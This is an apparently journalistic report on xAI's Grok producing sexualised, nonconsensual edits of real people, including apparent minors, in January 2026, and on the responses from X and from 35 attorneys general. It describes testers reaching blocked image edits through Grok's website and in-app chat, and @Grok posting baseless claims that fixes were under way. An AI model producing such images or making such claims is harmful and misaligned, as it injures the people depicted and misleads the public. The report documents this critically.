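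That would be about 80 items, but nobody can extrapolate from that number. The links had been archived since August 2025, so many may have been unrelated to the surge at New Year. People had also chosen to share these links, so the content may be more or less extreme than what users kept private. AI Forensics later analysed about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Its brief does not explain how it chose the conversations, so nobody can extrapolate from that result either.

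### Legality, consent and age

None of the counts shows how many images were illegal. Bouchaud's report explicitly makes no legal assessment, and the other teams' categories do not match any statute.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that identifies CSAM, did make a legal judgement, but only about a small amount of material. On 8 January, its *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reported that users of a dark web forum had boasted of making sexualised and topless images of girls with Grok Imagine. The foundation's analysts put the girls' ages at 11 to 13 and considered the images CSAM under UK law. They said the images appeared to come from Grok, which is not proof. Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that the foundation had found nothing as clearly illegal among Grok's images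 on X. This suggests that the worst material was not on X, where nearly all the counting took place, though it does not establish that X had none.

Consent is just as hard to count. The Center did not look at the requests behind its images, so its 3 million mixes edited photographs of real people with pictures of people who do not exist. Bouchaud's other sample, of 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok, offers some indirect evidence. About 95 percent were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those the person calling on Grok was not the author of the original post. Only 6 percent of the images showed public figures whom Gemini could identify, so most of the others probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers. This makes it very likely that nonconsensual edits were common. It does not give a percentage, because the 50,000 posts included every kind of question to Grok, and perhaps only a quarter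 asked for a picture. (AI Forensics' later brief wrongly describes all 50,000 as requests for images.)

Estimates of age are the least certain. Software and human reviewers can judge only how old someone looks, and even a small error rate can distort the count when the images they are looking for are rare. If a reviewer mistook an adult for a child in one of every 400 images, a sample of 20,000 would contain about 50 false cases, roughly half the Center's count of 101.

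Bouchaud found 30 images of young people in minimal attire in a sample of the same size. Scaled up the same way, that would be about 7,000 images on X, compared with the Center's 23,000. The two samples come from different weeks, and the Center's definition also included sexual poses, so both figures could be right. Either way, @Grok probably posted thousands of sexualised images of people who looked like children. Engadget reported that 29 percent of those in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

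Musk said on 14 January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and put the number at "literally zero". The counts from X mostly measured revealing clothing, and the Center's figure for children does not separate out nudity, so they do not directly contradict him. His statement was also about what he knew. But he made it six days after the Internet Watch Foundation announced that it had found topless images of girls, and he did not address the sexualised pictures of clothed children that researchers had already reported. In September 2026 a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*).

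## What xAI changed between 2 and 22 January 2026

In the first two weeks of January, X warned users about illegal requests and then let only paying subscribers get pictures from @Grok. On 14 January, the day Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors, X announced that the @Grok account would stop editing photographs of real people to put them in bikinis. Each measure covered only some of the ways to reach Grok's image tools.

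### The first statements

On 1 January, a user complained on X that the feature could put children in bikinis. xAI's earliest response was an informal reply from an employee, who said the team was "looking into further tightening" its guardrails, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, an American television station.

The next day @Grok posted that there had been "lapses in safeguards" and that "we" were urgently fixing them. Reuters' *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026) quotes other posts in which the account described "isolated cases" and said that improvements were under way to block such requests entirely. The chatbot had generated these posts in reply to users, as it had the earlier apology, and a language model has no information about what a company's engineers are doing unless someone provides it. Many outlets nevertheless treated the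 posts as promises from the company.

X made its first official statement on Saturday 3 January, through its Safety account. It said it removed illegal content, including CSAM, permanently suspended accounts and worked with the authorities "as necessary". It also repeated Musk's warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Belanger (2026) pointed out in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* that the statement announced no change to Grok.

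Musk had given the warning in reply to a user who compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen for what its owner writes. Belanger objected that an image generator, unlike a pen, can produce something its user did not ask for, as Grok had with the videos of Taylor Swift. A user who received an illegal picture by accident could not delete it, because it was on @Grok's account.

The warning also applied only to illegal content, and X did not explain what it considered illegal. Many laws on intimate images do not cover bikini pictures, so a user who wanted to edit a stranger's photo to show them in a bikini could have concluded that the warning did not apply.

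X's usual enforcement method was poorly suited even to clearly illegal images made by Grok. The company had said in September 2025 that it found most CSAM automatically by hashing, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of each file and compares it with those of known images. A picture that Grok has just made has no fingerprint on file, so X would have to find it another way or wait for someone to report it.

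X's new terms of service, which took effect on 15 January, also made users responsible for the AI content they create, according to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026). xAI said almost nothing. When the Associated Press asked for comment, it received the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies", Fortune reported.

The warning had no visible effect on the number of images. Genevieve Oh, the researcher whose hourly figure the Illinois Attorney General later quoted, counted 6,659 sexualised images an hour on Monday 5 January and 7,751 in one hour on Wednesday, according to NBC News' *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash*. Oh downloaded @Grok's image replies for one hour each day, so some of the 16 percent rise may reflect the hour chosen. (The widely quoted figure of 6,700 an hour may therefore rest on a single hour, not the full day that Bloomberg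 described.)

### The subscriber limit of 9 January

Late on Thursday 8 January, US time, @Grok began refusing image requests from users who did not pay. It replied that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers" and included a link to subscribe. Until then, these features had been free on X up to a daily limit, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

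Neither X nor Musk explained the change at the time, so journalists tested its scope themselves. The Verge found on 9 January that people without a subscription could still edit images on X, and Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* confirmed it. The limit applied when users tagged @Grok in a post, but not when they used the "Edit Image" button, the Grok chat inside X, or Grok's separate website and app.

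NBC News tried several of these routes with photographs of a clothed person who had agreed to the test. The standalone app put the person in a more revealing swimsuit and in sexualised situations. The Grok chat inside X still complied with requests for swimsuits and underwear. Neither required a paid account.

X seems to have done more than limit @Grok to paying subscribers. That limit alone would have let paying users continue, but NBC News reviewed the account's replies on Friday morning and found that @Grok had largely stopped producing sexualised images of identifiable people. The Record's *Elon Musk’s X says it will block Grok from making sexual images* is more cautious, reporting that the flow of such images slowed after the limit but did not stop.

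X later defended the limit as a way to hold people who abused the tool "accountable". This has some merit, since subscribers usually leave a payment record and are easier to trace, but paying for an account has no bearing on whether the woman in the photograph agreed to the edit. The British prime minister's office said that X had simply turned the creation of unlawful images "into a premium service", and a women's group called the change the "monetization of abuse". Victims and lawmakers called it "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

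That day, Musk wrote that the British government "want any excuse for censorship". He also shared pictures of Prime Minister Keir Starmer in a bikini that users said they had made with rival AI tools. By sharing them, he implied that critics were singling out Grok for something other companies' products could also do.

### The announcement of 14 January

On the evening of Wednesday 14 January, X's Safety account posted "@Grok Account Image Generation Updates". The post set out three rules:

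- @Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". This applied to all users, including subscribers.
- Only subscribers could use @Grok to create or edit images of any kind, which confirmed the limit of 9 January.
- X would "geoblock", or block by location, the generation of images of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" wherever such images are illegal. This applied to all users, both through @Grok and through "Grok in X".

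The first and third rules seem to overlap, and The Record said it was unclear what X was preventing everywhere and what it was only geoblocking. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the reading that best fits the wording. On that reading, @Grok would refuse to alter a real person's photograph in this way anywhere, but would refuse to generate a new picture of a real person in a bikini only where that is illegal.

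An image model can draw a celebrity without being given a photograph, but it usually needs one to depict a private person. The worldwide ban on photo edits therefore covered the method that most threatened ordinary users, but only when the request went through @Grok. The rule did not mention the Grok chat inside X, and none of the three rules mentioned Grok's separate website and app.

An X spokesperson said they understood the geoblock to apply to "both its app and website", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*. That could mean X's own app and website, which the post already covered, or Grok's, which it did not.

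The table follows the text of the announcement and, for 9 January, what journalists found.

| Route | Subscriber limit (9 January) | Ban on revealing edits (14 January) | Geoblock (14 January) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging @Grok on X | Closed to non-subscribers | Closed to all users | Closed where illegal |
| "Edit Image" button on X | Left open | Not mentioned | Unclear, because the button led to Grok's website |
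| Grok chat inside X | Left open | Not mentioned | Closed where illegal |
| Grok website and app | Left open | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

X did not list the places where the geoblock applied. An AFP report on SpaceDaily said the next day that the locations were unclear, and Reuters still called the jurisdictions "unspecified" in February.

The legal test is also hard to apply. A geoblock that closely followed laws like Michigan's would probably not stop ordinary bikini pictures. British lawmakers were still working to make such images illegal when X made the announcement, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down*. A geoblock also normally depends on the user's location, so it would not protect a woman in a country that bans these pictures from someone who requests them in a country where they are legal.

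The announcement did less about pictures @Grok had already posted. X said it continued to remove "high-priority violative content", and gave CSAM and non-consensual nudity as examples. Editing someone into a bikini does not make a nude image, so X had not clearly promised to remove the kind of picture it had just stopped @Grok from making.

### What tests found after 14 January

Testers soon found that @Grok's new limits did not extend to Grok's own website. On 15 January, Gizmodo used the website to generate a picture of Musk in a bikini and then to remove the bikini. WIRED used free accounts on the website in Britain and the United States to remove the clothing from photographs of two men. In Britain, a WIRED reporter had to enter a year of birth before Grok's app produced a similar image. This check could at most keep children from using the tool, since it did not establish whether the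 man in the picture had agreed.

Those tests used pictures of men, though most of the people Grok's users had targeted were women. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics told WIRED that an edit of someone who appeared to be a woman also worked in Grok Imagine, and that the website still produced photorealistic nudity. Journalists at The Verge and Bellingcat also made sexualised images while in Britain. Other users told WIRED that they could no longer make the images and videos they used to, so xAI may have tightened some controls outside X or applied them unevenly.

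A handful of successful requests show that anyone @Grok refused could try again on the website without paying, but they don't show how often Grok complied.

The results on X itself were more mixed. Bouchaud said that the website could generate nudity "in ways that Grok on X cannot", which suggests that X had stronger safeguards. But Gizmodo could still reach the image generator with a free account through the Grok chat inside X. In *X says it's stopping Grok from putting real people in bikinis*, Molla described a subscriber who replied to the announcement by asking @Grok to put the post "in a bikini". @Grok answered with a picture of a woman in a bikini who did not appear to be a real person, so the picture probably did not break the new rule. Molla then edited it without a subscription, which shows that the subscriber limit still had gaps.

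On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding Grok Imagine images or videos of people it suspected were minors, and it reported them to French regulators. On 22 January *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on technology, rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable". The group had tested the mobile app, the website and the @Grok account, and it criticised their age checks and content moderation. Apple's app store listed the app as suitable from the age of 13.

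### How far the volume fell

There is good evidence that @Grok publicly posted far fewer images showing minimal attire. AI Forensics found that their share of @Grok's images fell from about half to under 10 percent. Their number probably fell more steeply, because non-subscribers could no longer get any pictures from @Grok. Bouchaud, whose group had by then collected about 90,000 Grok images, told WIRED that only verified accounts had been able to generate images on X since 9 January. Bouchaud also said that bikini pictures of women had become rare and that X seemed to have "pulled the plug".

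Most of that drop came before X announced its new rules on the evening of 14 January, US time. AI Forensics' second sample covers 13 and 14 January, so nearly all of it must predate the announcement. The subscriber limit probably explains part of the drop, and the unannounced tightening that NBC News noticed on 9 January may explain much of the rest. If so, the ban on revealing edits partly made official the restrictions X had already begun to apply.

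These figures cover only @Grok's public posts. Nobody outside xAI could count the images that users made on Grok's website and app, and some users may have switched to those once @Grok began refusing requests. The fall on X is therefore not evidence that people made fewer such images overall, but it still mattered to the people depicted, because their followers could see @Grok's replies.

### The meeting with attorneys general

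State officials were in touch with the companies before they sent the letter. When NBC News contacted several attorneys general's offices around 9 January, Florida's said it was "currently in discussions with X" about protecting children, and those of Massachusetts, Missouri, Nebraska and New York said they were monitoring Grok. Florida did not sign the later letter.

Several of the attorneys general who later signed the letter met representatives of xAI. The meeting took place days before the letter of 23 January, according to CNHI, an American newspaper group. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, attended and afterwards helped to write the letter, according to his office's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI Demanding Change* (2026). Sunday said he was "encouraged by xAI's willingness to meet". The announcement does not give the date of the meeting or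 name the company's representatives.

The discussion covered xAI's efforts to prevent and remove nonconsensual images and to report offenders to law enforcement, according to Kelley Drye. By then xAI was also making commitments to Asian governments that had blocked Grok.

The attorneys general seem to have relied at least partly on xAI's account of its progress. Pennsylvania's announcement says xAI "has recently implemented limited measures", while the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026) says only that the company "has indicated" that it did so. Both say the measures appear to have reduced the volume of this content. The letter quoted X's promise about revealing edits and said the measures "may not have completely solved the issues".

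## The letter of 23 January 2026

The 35 attorneys general sent the letter to xAI on a Friday, nine days after X announced that @Grok would stop editing photographs of real people to show them in bikinis. Democrats William Tong of Connecticut and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina led the group with Republicans Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania and Derek Brown of Utah. The attorneys general acknowledged that xAI had made changes, explained why they doubted these were enough, and asked for the company's plans on four points.

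### Signatories, date and legal status

The signatories listed by the Connecticut Attorney General come from 31 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice, Jackson and Brown set up a bipartisan task force in 2025 to identify safeguards that AI developers should follow, and it first met the week before the letter.

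Press reports give several other totals. The Daily Campus wrote that Tong "is joined by 35" attorneys general, which would make 36. Social Media Today put the number at 37, perhaps by adding California and Florida, which were dealing with the company separately. Caribbean Life counted 33 states besides New York, but the official list has 30. Urban Mag's *New York AG Letitia James-Led Bipartisan Coalition Presses xAI Over Grok Safeguards* omits Delaware and Virginia from its list.

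California's own letter of 16 January was much tougher. The California Attorney General gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing and named the state laws he believed the company was violating, including provisions on CSAM and unfair business practices. The 35 attorneys general wanted an immediate answer, but the announcements from Connecticut and the District of Columbia include no deadline. Florida's office had said earlier in January that it was in discussions with X.

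The attorneys general sent a single letter on Friday 23 January, but some reports date it to Monday 26 January because several offices did not announce it until then. PhillyVoice's *Pa., N.J. attorneys general join push to halt nonconsensual sexual deepfakes* (2026) says that the attorneys general of Pennsylvania and New Jersey signed it on Monday, and Caribbean Life also gives that date. The Oklahoma Attorney General's *Drummond demands xAI take action to protect children* (2026), a press release of the 26th, implies the same date by stating that Gentner Drummond "today is demanding" action. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI* (2026) is also dated the 26th but says that the group sent the letter on Friday. Other offices had announced it that Friday, including those of Connecticut, Illinois, Wisconsin and the Virgin Islands (U.S. Virgin Islands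 Department of Justice, *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI*).

The attorneys general addressed the letter to xAI, and it was not a lawsuit. Two of the signatories, Oregon and Virginia, later sued on 23 November 2026, in separate cases that each state brought on its own behalf. Duncan (2026) announced this for Oregon's justice department in *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*.

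### What the attorneys general said Grok had done

The attorneys general wrote that they were concerned about AI-made intimate imagery of real people, including children, "wherever it is made or found", according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026). They acknowledged that other companies' tools could produce such imagery, but thought Grok "merits special attention".

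The attorneys general linked Grok to a longer effort against nudify tools. In a passage quoted by CNHI, they wrote that states and companies had been trying for several years to curb these tools because people used them to "embarrass, intimidate, and exploit" others by taking away control over how their bodies appear. They said that people were using Grok's pictures against "public figures and ordinary social media users alike", a line quoted in the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. Bouchaud's sample for AI Forensics supports the point about ordinary users, since few of the images showed recognisable public figures.

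CNHI also quotes the letter slightly differently from the press releases. Most of the releases quote the attorneys general as writing that the ability to create nonconsensual images "appears to be a feature, not a bug", while CNHI has "appeared". The past tense better fits the surrounding sentences, which describe what Grok "was" enabling and "seemed" to encourage. If CNHI copied the letter correctly, the attorneys general were describing how Grok had worked before the January changes, and the press releases changed this into a claim about how it still worked.

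The attorneys general seem to have relied mainly on journalists and outside researchers for their facts. The Wisconsin Department of Justice was the most careful to attribute the claims about Grok, citing "media reports" and "public reporting" and writing that "it is alleged" that Grok had made sexualised images of children. Other offices stated these claims as fact.

The attorneys general also cited different numbers in their announcements. North Carolina used the New York Times count of 4.4 million images, and Illinois used Genevieve Oh's hourly rate. (Social Media Today misreported that rate as "over 6,000 sexualized images per day", which is too low by a factor of 24.) The D.C. Attorney General wrote that "tens of thousands" of exploitative images had appeared on X and gave no source. That is far below the Times estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women, but the office may have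 meant only the more explicit pictures.

### The evidence about children

Summaries differ on the letter's most serious factual claim, which concerns children. Kelley Drye wrote that the attorneys general described reports of "thousands of images of children 'in minimal attire'". But according to the passage quoted in The Daily Campus, over half of a set of images showed people in minimal attire, and some of those people appeared to be children.

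Bouchaud used the category "minimal attire" for the sample of 20,000 images, so both versions probably come from that study. Half the sample would be about 10,000 images, which would explain the "thousands", but nearly all of those showed adults. Bouchaud found 30 that showed girls or very young women in minimal attire. The law firm seems to have applied the total for everyone to children alone.

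Estimates for X as a whole suggest that @Grok may still have posted thousands of sexualised images of people who looked like children. But those estimates are based on apparent age, and the passage in The Daily Campus gives no total for children.

The attorneys general also described photorealistic images of "very young" people engaged in sexual activity, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. This closely matches Bouchaud's description of some material from Grok's own website. The Insider article uses an ellipsis to join this phrase to a sentence about Grok altering images of children, which makes it look as if users had made all this material from photographs of real children. Bouchaud judged only how the people looked, and some of them may not be real.

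If the phrase comes from that study, the attorneys general knew that the worst known material was on Grok's website, which X's announcement of 14 January had not mentioned.

### Why the January changes did not satisfy them

In a passage quoted by Social Media Today, the attorneys general recognised that xAI had taken measures to prevent NCII and thanked it for its recent meeting with several of them. They were less polite about its rule against making revealing edits, which they introduced with the words "you claim".

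The attorneys general had good reason for doubt. Within a day of X's announcement, WIRED and Gizmodo had shown that Grok's website would still undress people in photographs. The rule the attorneys general quoted applied only to the @Grok account, so xAI could follow it fully without changing the website.

The attorneys general also wanted safeguards that reduced the making of nonconsensual intimate images across X and Grok, rather than only putting it "behind a paywall", according to Caribbean Life. For the @Grok account, the paywall complaint was a little out of date by 23 January, because X's rules had barred everyone, including subscribers, from having the account put real people in bikinis since 14 January. The objection was stronger for the rest of Grok, although a paywall was not really the problem there, because testers had used the website and the chat inside X without paying.

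The law firm Kelley Drye reports that the attorneys general also criticised X for failing to act on users' requests to take down nonconsensual content. The complaint matches the account of Maddie, the 23-year-old student, who told Bloomberg that she had reported pictures of herself and never got a reply. The attorneys general urged the company to honour such requests before the federal removal duty took effect in May.

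Even blocking every new image would not have met all these concerns. The attorneys general told xAI that, having built the tools and let them "run rampant for a time", it must "do more than disable their use". A company that stops a harmful practice usually has some responsibility for the damage already done, and here the damage was continuing because anyone could still find and copy the pictures that remained on X.

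The attorneys general anticipated that xAI might claim it lacked the resources. In a passage quoted by the Oklahoma Attorney General, they wrote that the company was investing "tens of billions of dollars" in AI, so it had to devote enough attention and resources to avoiding harm. Money would help with reviewing reports and removing pictures, but it would help less with prevention, because no filter can detect consent.

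Most of the offices said they wanted assurances that the safeguards were "effective, durable, and consistently enforced". They asked for durability because users had found ways around Grok's May 2025 refusals within weeks.

### The four demands

The press releases shorten the demands to four brief points. Caribbean Life, Kelley Drye and Social Media Today give more of the detail. Put together, the attorneys general asked xAI to explain how it would

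1. ensure that Grok no longer produces CSAM or nonconsensual intimate images, including pictures of people in bikinis, underwear, revealing clothing or suggestive poses;
2. eliminate the nonconsensual content that Grok has already produced;
3. suspend the users who created it and report them to the authorities where appropriate; and
4. let X users control whether Grok can edit their content, with at least an easy way to stop @Grok from replying to their posts or editing their images when someone else asks.

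Other summaries count the same requests differently. Mondaq's *AGs Demand xAI Do More To Stop Grok Deepfakes* lists five because it treats platform-wide safeguards as a separate request. Urban Mag lists six because it also separates suspending users from reporting them.

#### Ending Grok's capacity to make the images

The detail about bikinis and poses makes the first demand much broader than it looks in the press releases. Many state laws on intimate images do not cover edits that put someone in an ordinary bikini, probably including the law in Michigan, which signed the letter. The attorneys general could ask for more in a letter than their statutes required, but they might not have won the same thing in court.

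The attorneys general also demanded much more than X's rules of 14 January provided. They wanted the limits to apply throughout Grok, even if bikini pictures were legal where the user lived.

It is harder to say what would count as compliance. In most of the announcements, the attorneys general ask xAI to ensure that Grok is "no longer capable" of producing these images. Taken literally, this might require xAI to remove either Grok's ability to draw nude bodies or its ability to preserve a face from a photograph, since the two together are enough to make a fake nude of a real person. Caribbean Life's version, in which xAI takes "all necessary measures" to ensure that Grok no longer produces the images, leaves more room for filters.

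Even to meet the milder version, xAI would probably have to refuse all edits that put a real person in revealing clothes, including edits people want to make to photographs of themselves. Some users would lose a harmless feature, but that loss seems small compared with the harm, and X had already accepted it for @Grok. As these outlets report the demands, the attorneys general did not ask xAI to stop Grok from making sexual images of fictional adults.

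#### Eliminating what already existed

The second demand would make xAI responsible for finding the pictures itself, whereas the removal duty in the Take It Down Act depends on a request from the person depicted. The difference matters because many of the people depicted may not know that the pictures exist.

Removing the pictures from X was a large task but a possible one. A single account, run by xAI, had posted them, normally in reply to the requests that prompted them. Outside researchers had sorted samples of @Grok's images with AI models and checked some of the results by hand. X could have done the same with the whole collection, or hidden all of the account's pictures from the worst weeks while it reviewed them. But no company could fully "eliminate" the images, because people had downloaded copies and posted them elsewhere.

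X's existing removal policy did not clearly cover bikini edits. The attorneys general had listed bikini pictures among the images Grok should stop making. If the same definition applied to removal, X would have had to take down far more than it had promised.

#### Suspending and reporting users

The offices described the third demand differently. The D.C. Attorney General limited it to users who had generated "illegal content" and said the action should include reporting them. The Connecticut Attorney General asked for action against users who had generated "this content", meaning all the nonconsensual images and CSAM. Caribbean Life and Urban Mag say xAI should suspend and report the users, while Digital Policy Alert's *35 State Attorneys General sent letter to xAI regarding nonconsensual intimate images* (2026) adds that xAI should report them "where applicable".

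Under the narrower reading, the attorneys general would have been asking for little that X had not already promised. X had said on 3 January that it permanently suspended accounts over illegal content and worked with the authorities as necessary. The wider reading would also cover users who had made humiliating but lawful pictures. The qualification about reporting makes sense here, because police could do nothing with a report about a lawful picture, though X could still suspend the user. Some of those users might fairly object that X's rules had not clearly forbidden bikini edits when they asked for them, and that Musk had been sharing a bikini picture of himself at the time.

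X would also need records to suspend users. If it deleted @Grok's pictures to meet the second demand without first noting who had requested them, it would lose the evidence it needed to meet the third.

#### Letting users refuse

The fourth demand comes closest to dealing with consent directly, because it lets a person decide instead of relying on software to guess. It also addresses the complaint of Mikomi, the costume performer, who had blocked Grok and posted a public refusal, neither of which helped. A working setting would have let her stay on X and keep her photographs out of other users' requests to @Grok.

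The protection would still have gaps. The minimum the attorneys general described applies to the @Grok account, so a stranger could save a photograph and upload it to Grok's website. People who appear in someone else's post would have no setting to change, nor would anyone without an X account, including most young children. An opt-out also helps only people who know about it. An opt-in, which would let @Grok edit a photograph only if the person who posted it had agreed beforehand, would protect more people, but the attorneys general did not specify which they wanted.

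WSHU's *Tong demands Grok remove nonconsensual AI sexual content* (2026) mistakenly says that such a control was expected to become a federal requirement in May 2026 under the Take It Down Act. The Act requires platforms to remove intimate images on request. It does not require them to let users stop an AI tool from editing their photographs, and the attorneys general had no federal rule to cite for this demand.

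### Conciliation and threats

Sunday and Tong presented the letter differently. Sunday said he was "encouraged" by xAI's willingness to meet, called the company an "industry pioneer and leader" and hoped the talks would lead to lasting changes. Tong said Musk and xAI had "unleashed this monster" and told xAI that the attorneys general were ready to use every legal remedy if the abuse continued.

The letter, which Sunday helped write, seems closer to his approach. In the passages that CNHI quotes, the attorneys general "strongly urge" xAI to be a leader in dealing with the harm. Kelley Drye describes the four demands as requests for information in "a continuing dialogue". The warning about legal remedies comes from Tong's press release, and no published quotation from the letter is as direct. The attorneys general did write, however, that xAI had an obligation to comply with the law.

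The letter's wording had to be acceptable to even the most cautious of the 35 attorneys general, but each could be blunter in a press release. WSHU reported that, according to Tong, "several" attorneys general were prepared to take legal action if xAI did not do more. In his own announcement, Tong made a stronger claim on behalf of the whole group, but the weaker one is probably more accurate. A joint letter does not commit anyone to a lawsuit, and each office would have to decide for itself whether its state's laws supported one.

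The attorneys general differed in tone, and not simply along party lines. Drummond, a Republican, called the protection of Oklahoma's children and citizens "non-negotiable" and told xAI to close "dangerous loopholes" immediately. Wisconsin's Josh Kaul, a Democrat, said only that companies must not allow their chatbots to be used to cause harm. Brian Schwalb of the District of Columbia went further than most and accused X of having "encouraged and profited from" the mass production of deepfake pornography.

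Sunday was also harsher than his remarks about the meeting suggest. He called the users' behaviour "all too predictable" and said that xAI should have dealt with it before releasing the feature. "You shouldn't wait for a car crash to put up guardrails," he added. Jackson also called the misuse "entirely predictable". Both men were rejecting the defence that xAI could not have foreseen the misuse. The reports of May and June 2025 had already weakened that defence.

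### Whether xAI replied

xAI does not appear to have answered the letter in public. It may have replied privately, since its representatives had met several of the signatories only days before, but neither the company nor the four leaders seem to have published any such reply. Without one, nobody outside those conversations can tell whether xAI accepted any of the four demands, or whether a later change to Grok was a response to the letter or to pressure from elsewhere.

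The closest thing to a public answer came on 23 November 2026, when Oregon and Virginia sued. SpaceXSI, as the business was by then called, said that it had responded quickly with stronger safeguards after "bad actors" abused Grok's picture and video generator, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026). It said that neither sexual content involving minors nor "explicit images of real people made without their consent" had any place on X or in Grok. It also said that when users tried to break its safeguards, it acted against their accounts and notified the police.

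That statement was a reply to the lawsuits, and it covers only part of what the attorneys general had asked for in January. It addresses preventing such images and punishing users, although "explicit" may not cover the bikini pictures. The passages Rankin quotes do not mention removing the images @Grok had already posted or letting X users stop Grok from using their photographs.

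## Why the attorneys general singled out Grok

The attorneys general wrote only to xAI, although they conceded that "other companies are also responsible for allowing NCII creation", in a passage that Social Media Today quotes. That passage and the longer extracts in CNHI contain five reasons for choosing Grok:

1. Grok had "promoted and facilitated" the making and public spreading of the images.
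2. It had made this "as easy as the click of a button".
3. xAI had used Grok's explicit output as a selling point, so the ability to make nonconsensual images looked like "a feature, not a bug".
4. xAI was the only major AI lab to connect such tools directly to a social network, one with hundreds of millions of users.
5. xAI was a market leader, so its steps against such images would "establish industry benchmarks".

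### The senators who wrote to six companies

Ten days earlier, eight Democratic senators had written to six companies instead of one. The U.S. Senate's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026), dated 13 January, was addressed to the heads of Alphabet, Meta, Reddit, Snap, TikTok and X. It relied partly on a WIRED report about people who used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. In one case, a Reddit user asked for such an edit in a community devoted to getting round AI safeguards, and another user supplied it. The letter cited the requests to Grok in late December as a further example.

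They asked for nine things by 29 January, including whether each company's definition of a deepfake or NCII covered suggestive pictures without nudity, what guidance its moderators followed, how it blocked edits and how it kept accounts from profiting. They also told the companies to preserve their records. They did not ask any company to switch off a feature, and described protecting people as a responsibility "shared by platforms, policymakers, and the broader ecosystem".

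That approach suits legislators, who need to know how an industry works before they regulate it. But it treated X, where the company's own account made and posted the pictures, the same as networks where users mostly upload pictures made elsewhere. It also left out OpenAI, probably because the senators were writing to social media companies. The attorneys general were dealing with one product and could ask for specific changes to it.

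The senators also asked whether companies that find a sexual deepfake notify the person it depicts. That point is missing from the published versions of the attorneys general's demands.

### What rival chatbots did with the same requests

The best comparison of Grok with its rivals is a Reuters test, reported in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating edits. They invented stories in which the person shown had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The reporters put the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and none produced an image.

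Reuters published these results after the letter, so the attorneys general could not have relied on them, but the results strongly support the claim that Grok made abuse easy. They do not show that the rivals were safe, because the reporters openly described the lack of consent, and such requests are the easiest kind to refuse. The WIRED report shows that some people got bikini edits from ChatGPT and Gemini and traded advice on how to do it. Misusing those tools seems to have taken some effort, whereas Grok often produced the images for people who admitted that the person in the photograph would object.

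The companies had similar written rules, but their models differed in whether they refused prohibited requests. OpenAI and Google ban nonconsensual intimate images in their usage policies, and Meta told Reuters that its AI tools would not comply with requests for them. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) pointed out that Grok's pictures of minors apparently violated xAI's own ban on sexualising children.

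Grok was also far easier to use than the forums where people ask strangers for such pictures, because @Grok answered anyone who tagged it. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed the text of 282,154 comments posted on 4chan, an anonymous message board, from June to November 2025. It matched only 62 of 17,702 requests for a picture to a reply that supplied one. The software probably missed some replies, but most people who asked seem to have got no picture.

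Dedicated nudify apps are about as easy to use as Grok, since a user uploads a photograph and gets the result within minutes. The argument about one-click ease therefore distinguishes Grok from the other big chatbots but not from the apps the attorneys general had been fighting for years.

### Promotion, and "a feature, not a bug"

xAI certainly advertised Grok's permissiveness, but neither spicy mode nor the bikini picture of himself that Musk shared advertised making sexual pictures of people who had not agreed.

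*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on more than a hundred sources to map the technologies behind AI-made nonconsensual intimate imagery. It cites journalists who documented thousands of advertisements for nudify apps on Instagram. If promotion had been the only test, the app makers would have been better targets than xAI, and Meta, which ran the advertisements, would also have faced questions. Sexual content was not unique to xAI either. The paper reports that other AI companies were beginning to add "spicy" or "erotica" modes.

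Musk's position was that any illegal picture was a bug. Kenya's The Star (2026) reports that he acknowledged that adversarial requests could sometimes produce unexpected results, but said that the company treated these as technical faults and fixed them immediately. The Reuters test is hard to square with this as an account of nonconsensual edits in general. The reporters stated plainly what they wanted, and Grok was still complying with most requests two weeks after Musk spoke. (They did not ask for full nudity, so many of the pictures may have been legal.)

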